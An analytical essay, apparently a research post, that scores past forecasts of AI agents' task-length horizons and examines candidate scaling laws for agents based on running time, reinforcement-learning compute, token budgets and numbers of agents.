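People who expected the trend to slow made worse predictions than those who extended it. One commenter in tdko's thread predicted that models would fall behind even the slower, seven-month trend before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, when that trend stood at about 3 hours. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked forecasts of advanced AI before 2030 that relied on straight lines on graphs. Its author added the note "It looks like I was wrong!" to the post in 2026.

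### Greenblatt, METR's staff and Cotra

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there were fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, because labs were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. Such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 then came out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The 8-hour figure described a fast scenario, not a median forecast, and models passed it only about half a year later, between November 2025 and February 2026.

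After GPT-5, Greenblatt became more cautious and forecast that the time horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years, between the 135 days of 2025 and the long-run 210. At that rate, it would reach two weeks (80 working hours) around the start of 2028. Greenblatt also lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. A commenter asked whether this was too large a change for one model release.

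In hindsight, the commenter had a point. If the time horizon doubles every 170 days from GPT-5 onward, it would reach 12 to 19 hours in September 2026, depending on which of METR's two estimates for GPT-5 we use. At METR's latest pace, AI would reach the two-week horizon around January 2027, a year earlier than forecast.

Greenblatt also forecast a 25% chance that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which has not yet resolved. This required the 80% horizon to double every 96 days. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is 4 to 7 hours, as the ratios for earlier models suggest, the horizon now has to double every 85 to 100 days to reach a month by then.

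In late 2025, when the longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR employee asked colleagues to forecast the horizon at the end of 2026. The 10 to 12 people who answered gave, on average, a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32, which implies a median of about 22 hours. One reader objected that this was far above the trend, and extrapolating the seven-month trend gives only about 10 hours. The respondents also put the chance that METR would have a clear figure to report at only about 60%.

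Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours. The horizon had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which would give just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, when Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

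| Forecast | Made | Method | Stated range | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: 80 hours at the start of 2028 | August 2025 | Rate between the recent and long-run trends | none for this figure | about 40 hours, ahead of this path |
| METR staff: about 22 hours at the end of 2026 | late 2025 | Poll | 68% above 16 hours, 29% above 32 | about 40 hours |
| Cotra: 24 hours at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Trend, adjusted upwards | 15 to 40 hours (20th to 80th percentile) | about 40 hours |
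| Cotra: over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | March 2026 | Judgment after one new model | none | about 40 hours |

The measured horizon is at the top of Cotra's first range, so that forecast was low but not badly wrong. Cotra's revised forecast looks too high so far. One more doubling by the end of December would bring the horizon to 80 hours, which METR probably couldn't distinguish from 100. Greenblatt and Cotra each revised their forecasts after one surprising model, in opposite directions, and both seem to have overcorrected.

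### Todd's score for 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd compared a wider set of forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

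Some of the forecasts come from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
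| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| First AI solution of a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, surveyed in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel but still forecast a FrontierMath score that was 62 percentage points too low. Todd had expected a score of 97% in 2030, and models came close to it more than three years early. Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within their stated intervals, and the two that fell outside were much too low. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

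The error arose partly because Todd had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. In the logistic formula behind the Epoch index, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a right answer by equal amounts. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.0, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.3. Going from 10% to 12%, also a two-point gain, multiplies them by only 1.2.

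"Almost everyone" is a little too strong for forecasts one year ahead. Epoch AI reviewed a survey about progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, while the result was 40.7%. The median forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60%, against a result of 72.6%), and for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (62%, against 82%). These misses are smaller than Todd's but in the same direction.

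### AI 2027 against the record

AI 2027 is one of the few well-known forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred. tdko reads its faster-than-exponential curve as giving an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August 2025, and by Todd's account models reached 3 hours only in April 2026. The curve was at least four months too early, while most of Todd's fellow forecasters were about eight months too late. Eli Lifland, an AI 2027 forecaster, replied to tdko that the published curve was a simplified version of their model, but accepted that people could reasonably judge them by it.

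The curve has since moved further ahead of the measurements. Naam puts it at 114 times Google's internal 80% horizon of nine minutes, or about 17 hours. That is two to four times GPT-6 Astra's probable 80% horizon on METR's tasks.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. Progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. Counting each prediction separately instead of averaging by category gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they trust those figures less. In July 2026, after more data came in, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

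Other parts of the scenario were too slow. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario was apparently too fast on benchmarks and too slow on the feedback that was supposed to drive benchmark progress, which is some reason to doubt its account of how the two are connected.

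### Which years to fit

In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. Greenblatt's figure of 170 days was a similar compromise. If growth either stays fast or returns to its old rate, a value in the middle may be less likely than either, so it would have been better to give both forecasts and a probability for each.

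The shorter fits in the backtest did better because the faster growth lasted. That doesn't make recent data the better guide in general, since nearly all these forecasts were tested against the same event. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, and if that had happened, the long fit would have done well. Very short fits can also overshoot. The fit to data since 2024 gave 57 hours, and Cotra's revision relied heavily on one model that came out two and a half months after the previous best.

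A projection for FrontierMath can depend heavily on a single starting score. The best score at the time of Epoch AI's survey was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's newly announced o3. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%. If the odds of a right answer kept growing at their average rate since the survey, the score in September 2026 would be 91% with 2% as the starting point, or 55% with 24%.

Part of the curve may also be based on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks.

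### How far to carry the line

An error in the doubling time has little effect on a projection at first. If a forecaster assumes seven months and the true figure is 3.6, the projection is too low by a factor of 1.8 after six months, 5.9 after 19 months and 29 after three years. The six-month error is about as large as the uncertainty in a single model's horizon, but the accuracy of a longer projection depends mostly on whether the growth rate holds.

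METR uses roughly this limit in its own safety work. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on an aggressive extrapolation over the following six months, but said it could not rule out a large break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough.

Such a break can make even a short projection badly wrong. GPT-6 Astra's testers had used data up to April 2026 to project that time horizons without written reasoning would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The model may have reached that level in September 2026.

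### Why the range should be wider than the band

Charts often show a shaded band around the fitted line. It covers uncertainty about the line itself, but a new model can also land above or below the line. For an ordinary straight-line fit to n models, the two standard errors are

band: s√(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S)

new model: s√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S)

Here s is the typical scatter of models around the line, x₀ is the forecast date, x̄ is the average release date, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each release date and that average. More data shrinks every term except the 1, which represents the new model's own scatter.

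Suppose we fit a trend line to 12 models spread evenly over six years, with a scatter of 0.6 doublings around the line, and extend it 19 months past the last model. If the line gives 6.5 hours, the 95% confidence band for the trend runs from about 3 to 13 hours, and the 95% prediction interval for a new model runs from about 2 to 21 hours. The measured 40 hours is outside both. The formula for these ranges assumes that the old growth rate continues, so a forecaster has to judge separately how likely it is to change.

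People tend to make their forecast ranges too narrow. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on AI progress by 2027. On one question about competitive programming, the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that no possible value fell within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

### Fitting only the record-setters

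METR fits its trend to models that were the best when they came out. This is sensible for measuring the frontier, but a model is more likely to set a record if its measurement is too high. A constant bias would raise the whole line without changing its slope. But measurements have become noisier as models have become too capable for the tasks, so the bias probably grows over time and makes the line steeper.

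As a rough example, suppose three equally good models come out together and only the highest score counts. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. METR's confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.44 doublings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a year later. The bias would then grow from 0.37 to 0.78 doublings over that year, and a true doubling time of four months would look like 3.5 months. The real effect should be smaller, because METR gives every model the same tasks and the models' errors are therefore partly correlated.

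Missing models can bias the line downward. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and by mid-2026 the chart had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If a missing model would have set a record, the chart understates the frontier until the next record-setting model appears on it.

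## What a scaling law for agents would relate, and the candidates so far

A scaling law for agents would relate an agent's performance to something that a lab or a user can buy more of. Forecasters who instead extrapolate performance from release dates get no warning before the trend's slope changes, because the dates don't cause the improvement.

METR's trend has an output (the time horizon) and a functional form (the exponential), but its only input is the date. To become a law, it would need a resource as its input and a stated range in which it holds. It would also have to predict models not used in the fit, as Hoffmann and colleagues' work on pretraining loss did with Chinchilla.

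For agents, at least five resources could serve as the input:

| Input | What more of it buys |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Better prediction of text |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | More practice on tasks with graded results |
| Tokens or money per task | Longer reasoning, more actions or more attempts |
| Running time | More rounds of work and feedback |
| Number of agents | Work in parallel, or several attempts at once |

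Labs pay for the first two once per model. Someone has to pay for the other three again on every task.

### Why success rates give S-curves

The output can be a success rate, a score or a time horizon, and the choice affects the shape of the formula. METR's curve links success rates to horizons. Suppose the horizon is a power law in some input x, so that h = cx^γ. Putting this into METR's formula gives the chance of success on tasks of a fixed length:

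p = 1/(1 + (x_mid/x)^(βγ))

Here x_mid is the amount of input at which the agent succeeds half the time. Plotted against the logarithm of x, the success rate follows an S-curve (a log-sigmoid), even though the underlying horizon has no upper limit.

The S-curve can be very wide. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a γ of 0.454 for effective compute. Combined with GPT-5's β of 0.815, this gives an exponent of 0.37. Going from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a given length multiplies the odds by 81, which would take about 140,000 times as much effective compute.

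### EdgeBench and running time

The candidate with the most data uses running time as its input. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, describes 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Agents can work on each task for at least 12 hours, and the recorded estimates of how long a human expert would need average 57 hours per task. An agent can test its work locally and submit it to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or other feedback.

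The Seed team gave five models three 12-hour attempts at every task. Including the longer runs and other experiments, the agents worked for about 38,000 hours. The team then averaged each model's best score so far over all 134 tasks and fitted

S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S is the average score out of 100 after t hours, and S_max is the ceiling. The score reaches half the ceiling at t_mid, and β now sets how steep the curve is. This is the log-sigmoid again, with an adjustable ceiling instead of 100%.

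A rough fit to the published averages for Claude Opus 4.8 gives a ceiling of 56, a t_mid of 0.78 hours and a β of 0.88. The fitted average after 12 hours is therefore 56/(1 + (0.78/12)^0.88), or about 51.4.

| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.3 | | |
| Formula | 39.0 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 55.0 |

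On this fit, the first two hours add 39 points, and the 60 hours after the twelfth add fewer than 4. A user who wants a much better result would gain more by waiting for the next model than by adding hours.

*EdgeBench* reports an R² of at least 0.997 for all five models. Such a high value is unsurprising, because a best score can never fall, and a flexible curve will fit almost any average that rises smoothly and slows down. Three other S-curves fitted nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line in log time had a typical error of 0.717 points.

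A Weibull curve with a ceiling of 53 fits the measured scores in the table about as well as the log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 56. The data show diminishing returns, but they don't determine how high the score would eventually go.

The Seed team also tested how well the formula forecasts progress. They fitted it to the first 6.5 hours of each average curve and predicted the rest, with a typical error below one point. For Claude Opus 4.8, though, a forecast of no further progress would have missed by only about two points, because most of the gain had already happened. Longer runs test the curve's shape better, and the formula also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks, with an R² of at least 0.993.

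### How earlier progress in a run helps later progress

*EdgeBench* offers a theory of why the curve has this form. It treats a task as a network of small pieces, each worth part of the score. Finishing one piece makes related pieces easier. For example, once a program runs, it becomes possible to find the remaining bugs. If x is the finished share, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), because the agent needs both finished pieces to build on and unfinished ones to work on.

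The theory then assumes that each further level of difficulty multiplies the number of possibilities the agent has to search. Equal steps in difficulty then take equal multiples of time, so the natural clock is the logarithm of t:

dx/d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

The solution is the log-sigmoid. This is compounding, but it happens inside one run and does nothing to train the next model.

An experiment supports the idea that agents build on their earlier work. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1. So luck over many tries doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the result doesn't favor the log-sigmoid over other curves with the same kind of feedback.

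### What the average over tasks hides

Progress on single tasks is far less smooth than the average. In one task, an agent had to recreate the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps. The largest came after the agent found that one component was limiting the total score.

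Averaging can also mix tasks that agents have nearly finished with tasks they have barely begun. Suppose half of the tasks have a t_mid of 6 minutes and the other half 10 hours, all with a β of 1.5. After one hour, the agent has 97% of the available score on the quick tasks and 3% on the slow ones, for an average of 50%. A single log-sigmoid would be rising fastest at 50%, but this average is almost flat there.

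If the midpoints are spread out more evenly, the flat stretch disappears and the average looks like one smooth S-curve, but it is much shallower than the curves for the individual tasks. If every task has a β of 2 and the midpoints typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, the combined curve has a β of about 0.65. The 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.8 may therefore reflect how much the tasks differ in length rather than how the agent learns on any of them.

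The theory avoids this problem by assuming that tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, and *EdgeBench* acknowledges that the fitted numbers mean less if they don't. One of the rival curves, the log-probit, follows from a simple spread of difficulties, and its typical error was only 0.008 points larger. A user also can't apply the average curve to a particular job, because an agent that has made no progress for three hours may be permanently stuck or may be one idea away from a large improvement.

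The curve also depends on the set-up. On 42 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on the full set was only 2.9 points, and GPT-5.5 had a smaller window of about 256,000 tokens. Running time also depends on how fast the provider's computers generate text, so t_mid would fall if they ran twice as fast, even with the same model.

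### Learning speed across models

In a separate experiment, *EdgeBench* compares models released since September 2025 on 18 tasks where they all scored about 7 points at the first attempt. It defines learning speed as the points gained in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A line through the two best models at each date gives a doubling time of about three months.

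This is another trend in calendar time, and it can't last long on this scale. A model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93, so if a model gained 30 points in two hours, its successors could double that gain only once. The three-month figure therefore depends on how far the models were from the maximum score.

The formula also needs three new numbers for every model, and nobody can calculate them from the model's training compute or from the previous model's curve. *EdgeBench* therefore has good evidence for a law of progress within a run, but that law can't predict the next model's progress before someone tests that model.

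### Reinforcement-learning compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted nearly the same formula to training. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (GPU-hours) to compare methods of reinforcement learning. For each method, they fitted

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of validation problems the model gets right, R₀ is that share before the training, and C is the compute spent on the training. R_max is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

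In a made-up example, a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds fewer than four points.

This law passed a harder test than the forecasts within a 12-hour run. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of training and predicted the results of a single run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They found that many choices in the training recipe change how much compute a given gain takes but barely change the performance ceiling, while others raise the ceiling. A lab that compares two recipes after short runs may therefore pick the one that improves faster but ends up performing worse.

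A ceiling for each recipe fits the view that progress consists of successive S-curves. But each ceiling applies to one recipe, base model and kind of problem, and a lab can change all three. The formula doesn't predict the next recipe's ceiling.

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) predicts the ceiling, but only for models trained on recorded examples of agents using synthetic apps. Adding more tasks per app brings a model to its ceiling faster, while adding more apps, or more numerous and complex sets of data for each task, raises the ceiling. The researchers fitted this law to the smaller training runs and tested it on runs with up to 16 times as much compute.

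The average error on those larger runs was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a law based only on the number of training examples. A forecaster who treated all data as equal would therefore have had about six times the error. The problem would probably be worse for real work, because its variety is harder to count than the number of apps in a synthetic environment.

### Tokens and money per task

An agent with a larger budget can work longer on one attempt or make several. In the simplest case, it makes k independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, and a checker recognises a correct one. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt succeeds 40% of the time with 10 attempts and 99.4% of the time with 100.

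Most of this gain disappears without a good checker. A review of ways to measure capability (METR, 2026) cites an experiment in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. When no program could verify the answers, the usual methods of choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how success varied with inference budget for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On five of the benchmarks they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. When a run became too long for the model's context window, the model summarised the earlier part and continued.

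Larger budgets helped a lot in cybersecurity, on FrontierMath and on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Splitting the budget among separate attempts worked best on questions that need no tools and worst on tasks where an agent changes files or programs as it goes, probably because each new attempt starts without that work.

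In some of the tests, a grader told the agent after each submission whether it was correct. Agents used at work rarely get this feedback, so those curves are closer to an upper estimate of what they would achieve there with the same budget. On the other hand, McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used the same simple methods for every benchmark, and a company could get better results from the same number of tokens by adapting its tools to the job.

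AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts the cybersecurity results into time horizons. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. If the relationship between budget and horizon is a power law, its exponent is ln 7/ln 20, or 0.65. For another recent model, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, which gives an exponent of 0.60.

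Newer models gain more from a large token budget, so the budget also affects the measured growth rate. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that estimate also held for the past year, the doubling time at the larger budget would be 2.9 months for the same models on the same tasks. A published doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without the token budget used to measure it.

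Longer tasks also need more tokens. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task with the time the task takes people. The number of tokens rose as human time to the power of about 0.7 to 1.0. The examples given with this figure suggest a much steeper rise, with an exponent of about 1.7, because they go from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task.

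If the fitted range of 0.7 to 1.0 is right and agents fail only for lack of tokens, the horizon should grow as the budget to the power of 1.0 to 1.4. The measured exponent of 0.65 is well below that, so agents must also fail long tasks for other reasons, such as bad plans or mistakes they don't notice.

Money is not yet much of an obstacle. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive.

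### Comparing agents and people at the same cost

If scores keep rising with spending, a fairer comparison gives people and agents the same budget. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the largest budget at which it still does at least as well as a person. On many tasks today, agents do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones, because agents' scores flatten sooner.

Suppose an agent scores 10x^0.2 on a task when it spends x dollars, and a person scores 2x^0.5. Both score about 29 at $214, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. If a new model scores 10% higher at every budget, the horizon rises 37%, to $294. If the person's exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same 10% improvement would multiply the horizon by 2.6.

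The multiplier depends on the gap between the two exponents. When they are close, the multiplier becomes very large, and METR warns that the measure is unstable. An expenditure horizon can therefore grow very rapidly while the agent's score improves slowly and at a constant rate, just as small gains in reliability per step produce large gains in task length.

### The number of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several agents do better than one with the same total compute. It compared 260 combinations of models, benchmarks and ways of organising the work. In some, the agents worked independently, and in others they took direction from a coordinator, talked to each other directly, or did both.

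The results ranged from an 81% improvement over a single agent to a 70% decline. The largest improvement came when a coordinator directed agents in financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning in a game, where each step depends on the ones before it. Extra agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, since there was less left to gain and coordination still used tokens.

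Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts performance from a weighted combination of measurements, such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and how much the agents repeat each other. It explained only 37% of the variation in performance on data left out of the fit, but it picked the best of five ways of organising the agents in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. The regression can help someone decide how to organise a system, but it doesn't give a formula for how performance grows with the number of agents.

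*AIRA_2*, a system of agents for machine-learning research, does have such a formula. *AIRA_2* (2026) measures performance as a percentile rank and fits

P = 100g/(g + 1)

where g grows with both the number of agents and the running time. If g is a power of time, this is the log-sigmoid from EdgeBench with the ceiling fixed at 100. The researchers fitted it to runs with one, two, four and eight agents over 72 hours. They used all of the configurations for their main model in the fit, which leaves none of those to test it on.

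The formula also assumes that enough agents would reach a perfect score. This simplification may be harmless for one to eight agents on research problems that allow many independent experiments, but it conflicts with the planning results of Kim and colleagues, where adding agents worsened performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems (2026)* lists the usual explanations for such limits: agents duplicate each other's work, their ideas are too similar, and coordination takes more work as the group grows.

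With a fixed budget, every agent added to a team also leaves less for the others. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyses this trade-off using the exponent that relates one agent's performance to its budget. With AISI's exponent of 0.65, an agent with an eighth of the budget has 0.26 times the horizon of an agent with the whole budget. To match that single agent, eight such agents would have to extend their horizon by a factor of 3.9 by working together. They could do so on a project that splits into eight parts, but probably not on a single long chain of reasoning.

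### A trial law for the time horizon

None of these candidates connects a lab's training budget to how long a task its agents can finish. Combining the power law for effective compute with the one for tokens gives a first attempt:

H = H₀ × (A × T)^γ × (b/b₀)^δ

As before, H is the horizon, T is training compute and A is the algorithmic gain. The new term, b, is the number of tokens the agent may use per task. H₀ is the horizon of a reference model with A = T = 1 and a budget of b₀ tokens per task.

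A constant δ can't be right, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. The simplest repair is to let δ rise with effective compute:

δ = δ₀ + δ₁ ln(A × T)

Each 1% increase in effective compute then raises the horizon by γ + δ₁ ln(b/b₀) percent, which is larger at higher budgets. In AISI's data, growth is 60% faster at 20 times the budget. Matching that requires δ₁ ln 20 = 0.6γ, which puts δ₁ at about 0.09.

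| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.454 | Measured on two families of open models |
| δ₀ | 0.65 | Calculated from two budgets on cybersecurity tasks |
| δ₁ | 0.09 | Guess that combines the two sources |
| Training compute, T | varies | Outside estimates, since most labs keep it secret |
| Algorithmic gain, A | varies | Inferred from other trends, with wide ranges |
| One γ for pretraining and reinforcement learning | assumed | Guess |

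The last row may be the weakest. The results of Khatri and colleagues suggest that gains from reinforcement learning compute level off at a ceiling that depends on the recipe, which a single power law for all training compute doesn't account for. The formula also includes the total tokens the agents use but not the number of agents, because adding agents can help or hurt depending on the task.

A law should make predictions that can fail. Take AISI's best model as the reference, with an 80% horizon of 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens. The trial law then gives these horizons:

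| Effective compute | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference model | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| 10 times as much | 5.7 hours | 75 hours |

The top row only repeats the data. The bottom row is a forecast that AISI could check with a later model, if the developer disclosed enough to estimate that model's effective compute.

The law already fits past data poorly. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example with fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in algorithms, the horizon at the smaller budget should double every 7.4 months, but AISI measured a doubling time of 4.7 months. To match that, effective compute would have to grow almost 50-fold a year, or γ would have to be about 0.71 on these tasks. Training may improve performance more on cybersecurity tasks than on the benchmarks used to estimate γ at 0.454. In that case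 the law would be less general than it looks, because each field would need its own γ.

### A term for AI's contribution to research

The trial law takes A as given. To include feedback, A has to depend on the research that produces it, and part of that research has to come from AI. The appendix in which Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers provides a starting point:

dA/dt = kA^(1−β)(E^(1−α)L^α)^λ

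E is experiment compute, L is research labor, and α is the weight of labor. As in their main model, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra inputs increase the amount of research. Their L includes only human labor. A simple way to add AI is to replace L with L × H^θ, where θ is the percentage by which effective research labor rises when the horizon H rises by 1%.

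Once growth has settled at a steady rate, with the budget per task fixed, the growth rate of the horizon is

g_H = γ[g_T + ρ(1 − α)g_E + ραg_L]/(1 − γραθ)

where ρ stands for λ/β. The numerator is the growth that would happen without feedback. The denominator shrinks as θ rises, which speeds growth up. With a γ of 0.454, a ρ of 0.95 and a labor weight of two thirds, γρα is 0.29.

| θ | Growth compared with no feedback |
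|---|---|
| 0 | the same |
| 1 | 1.4 times as fast |
| 2 | 2.4 times as fast |
| 3 | 7.3 times as fast |
| above 3.5 | no steady rate, because growth keeps accelerating |

Below the threshold, the horizon still grows exponentially but at a faster rate, so a straight line on METR's chart is compatible with any θ from zero to about 3.5.

Public trends can't narrow down θ, because horizons, chips and research staff all grew together. If the horizon's growth rate doubled, either a θ of 1.7 with the inputs growing as before or a θ of zero with all the inputs growing twice as fast would explain it.

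To estimate θ, researchers need cases in which the AI is the only input that changes. A lab could randomly assign its teams an older or a newer model, give them equal compute, and measure how much each team improves a fixed training recipe. In METR's pilot experiment of this kind, people with the newer model worked 1.8 times as fast. If we assume for illustration that the newer model had four times the older one's horizon, θ would be ln 1.8/ln 4, or 0.42, and feedback would make progress about 14% faster.

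The lab would also have to measure A without using the horizon, or the estimate of θ would be partly circular. It could train a small model with each quarter's recipe on the same amount of compute and compare the results, although this would miss improvements that work only at large scale. It would need monthly records of experiment compute, staff and the tokens that research agents use as well. Without the token records, a lab that merely ran more agents would seem to have better ones. METR saw internal data on several of these quantities at Anthropic, but outsiders can't use them to estimate θ because of the redactions.
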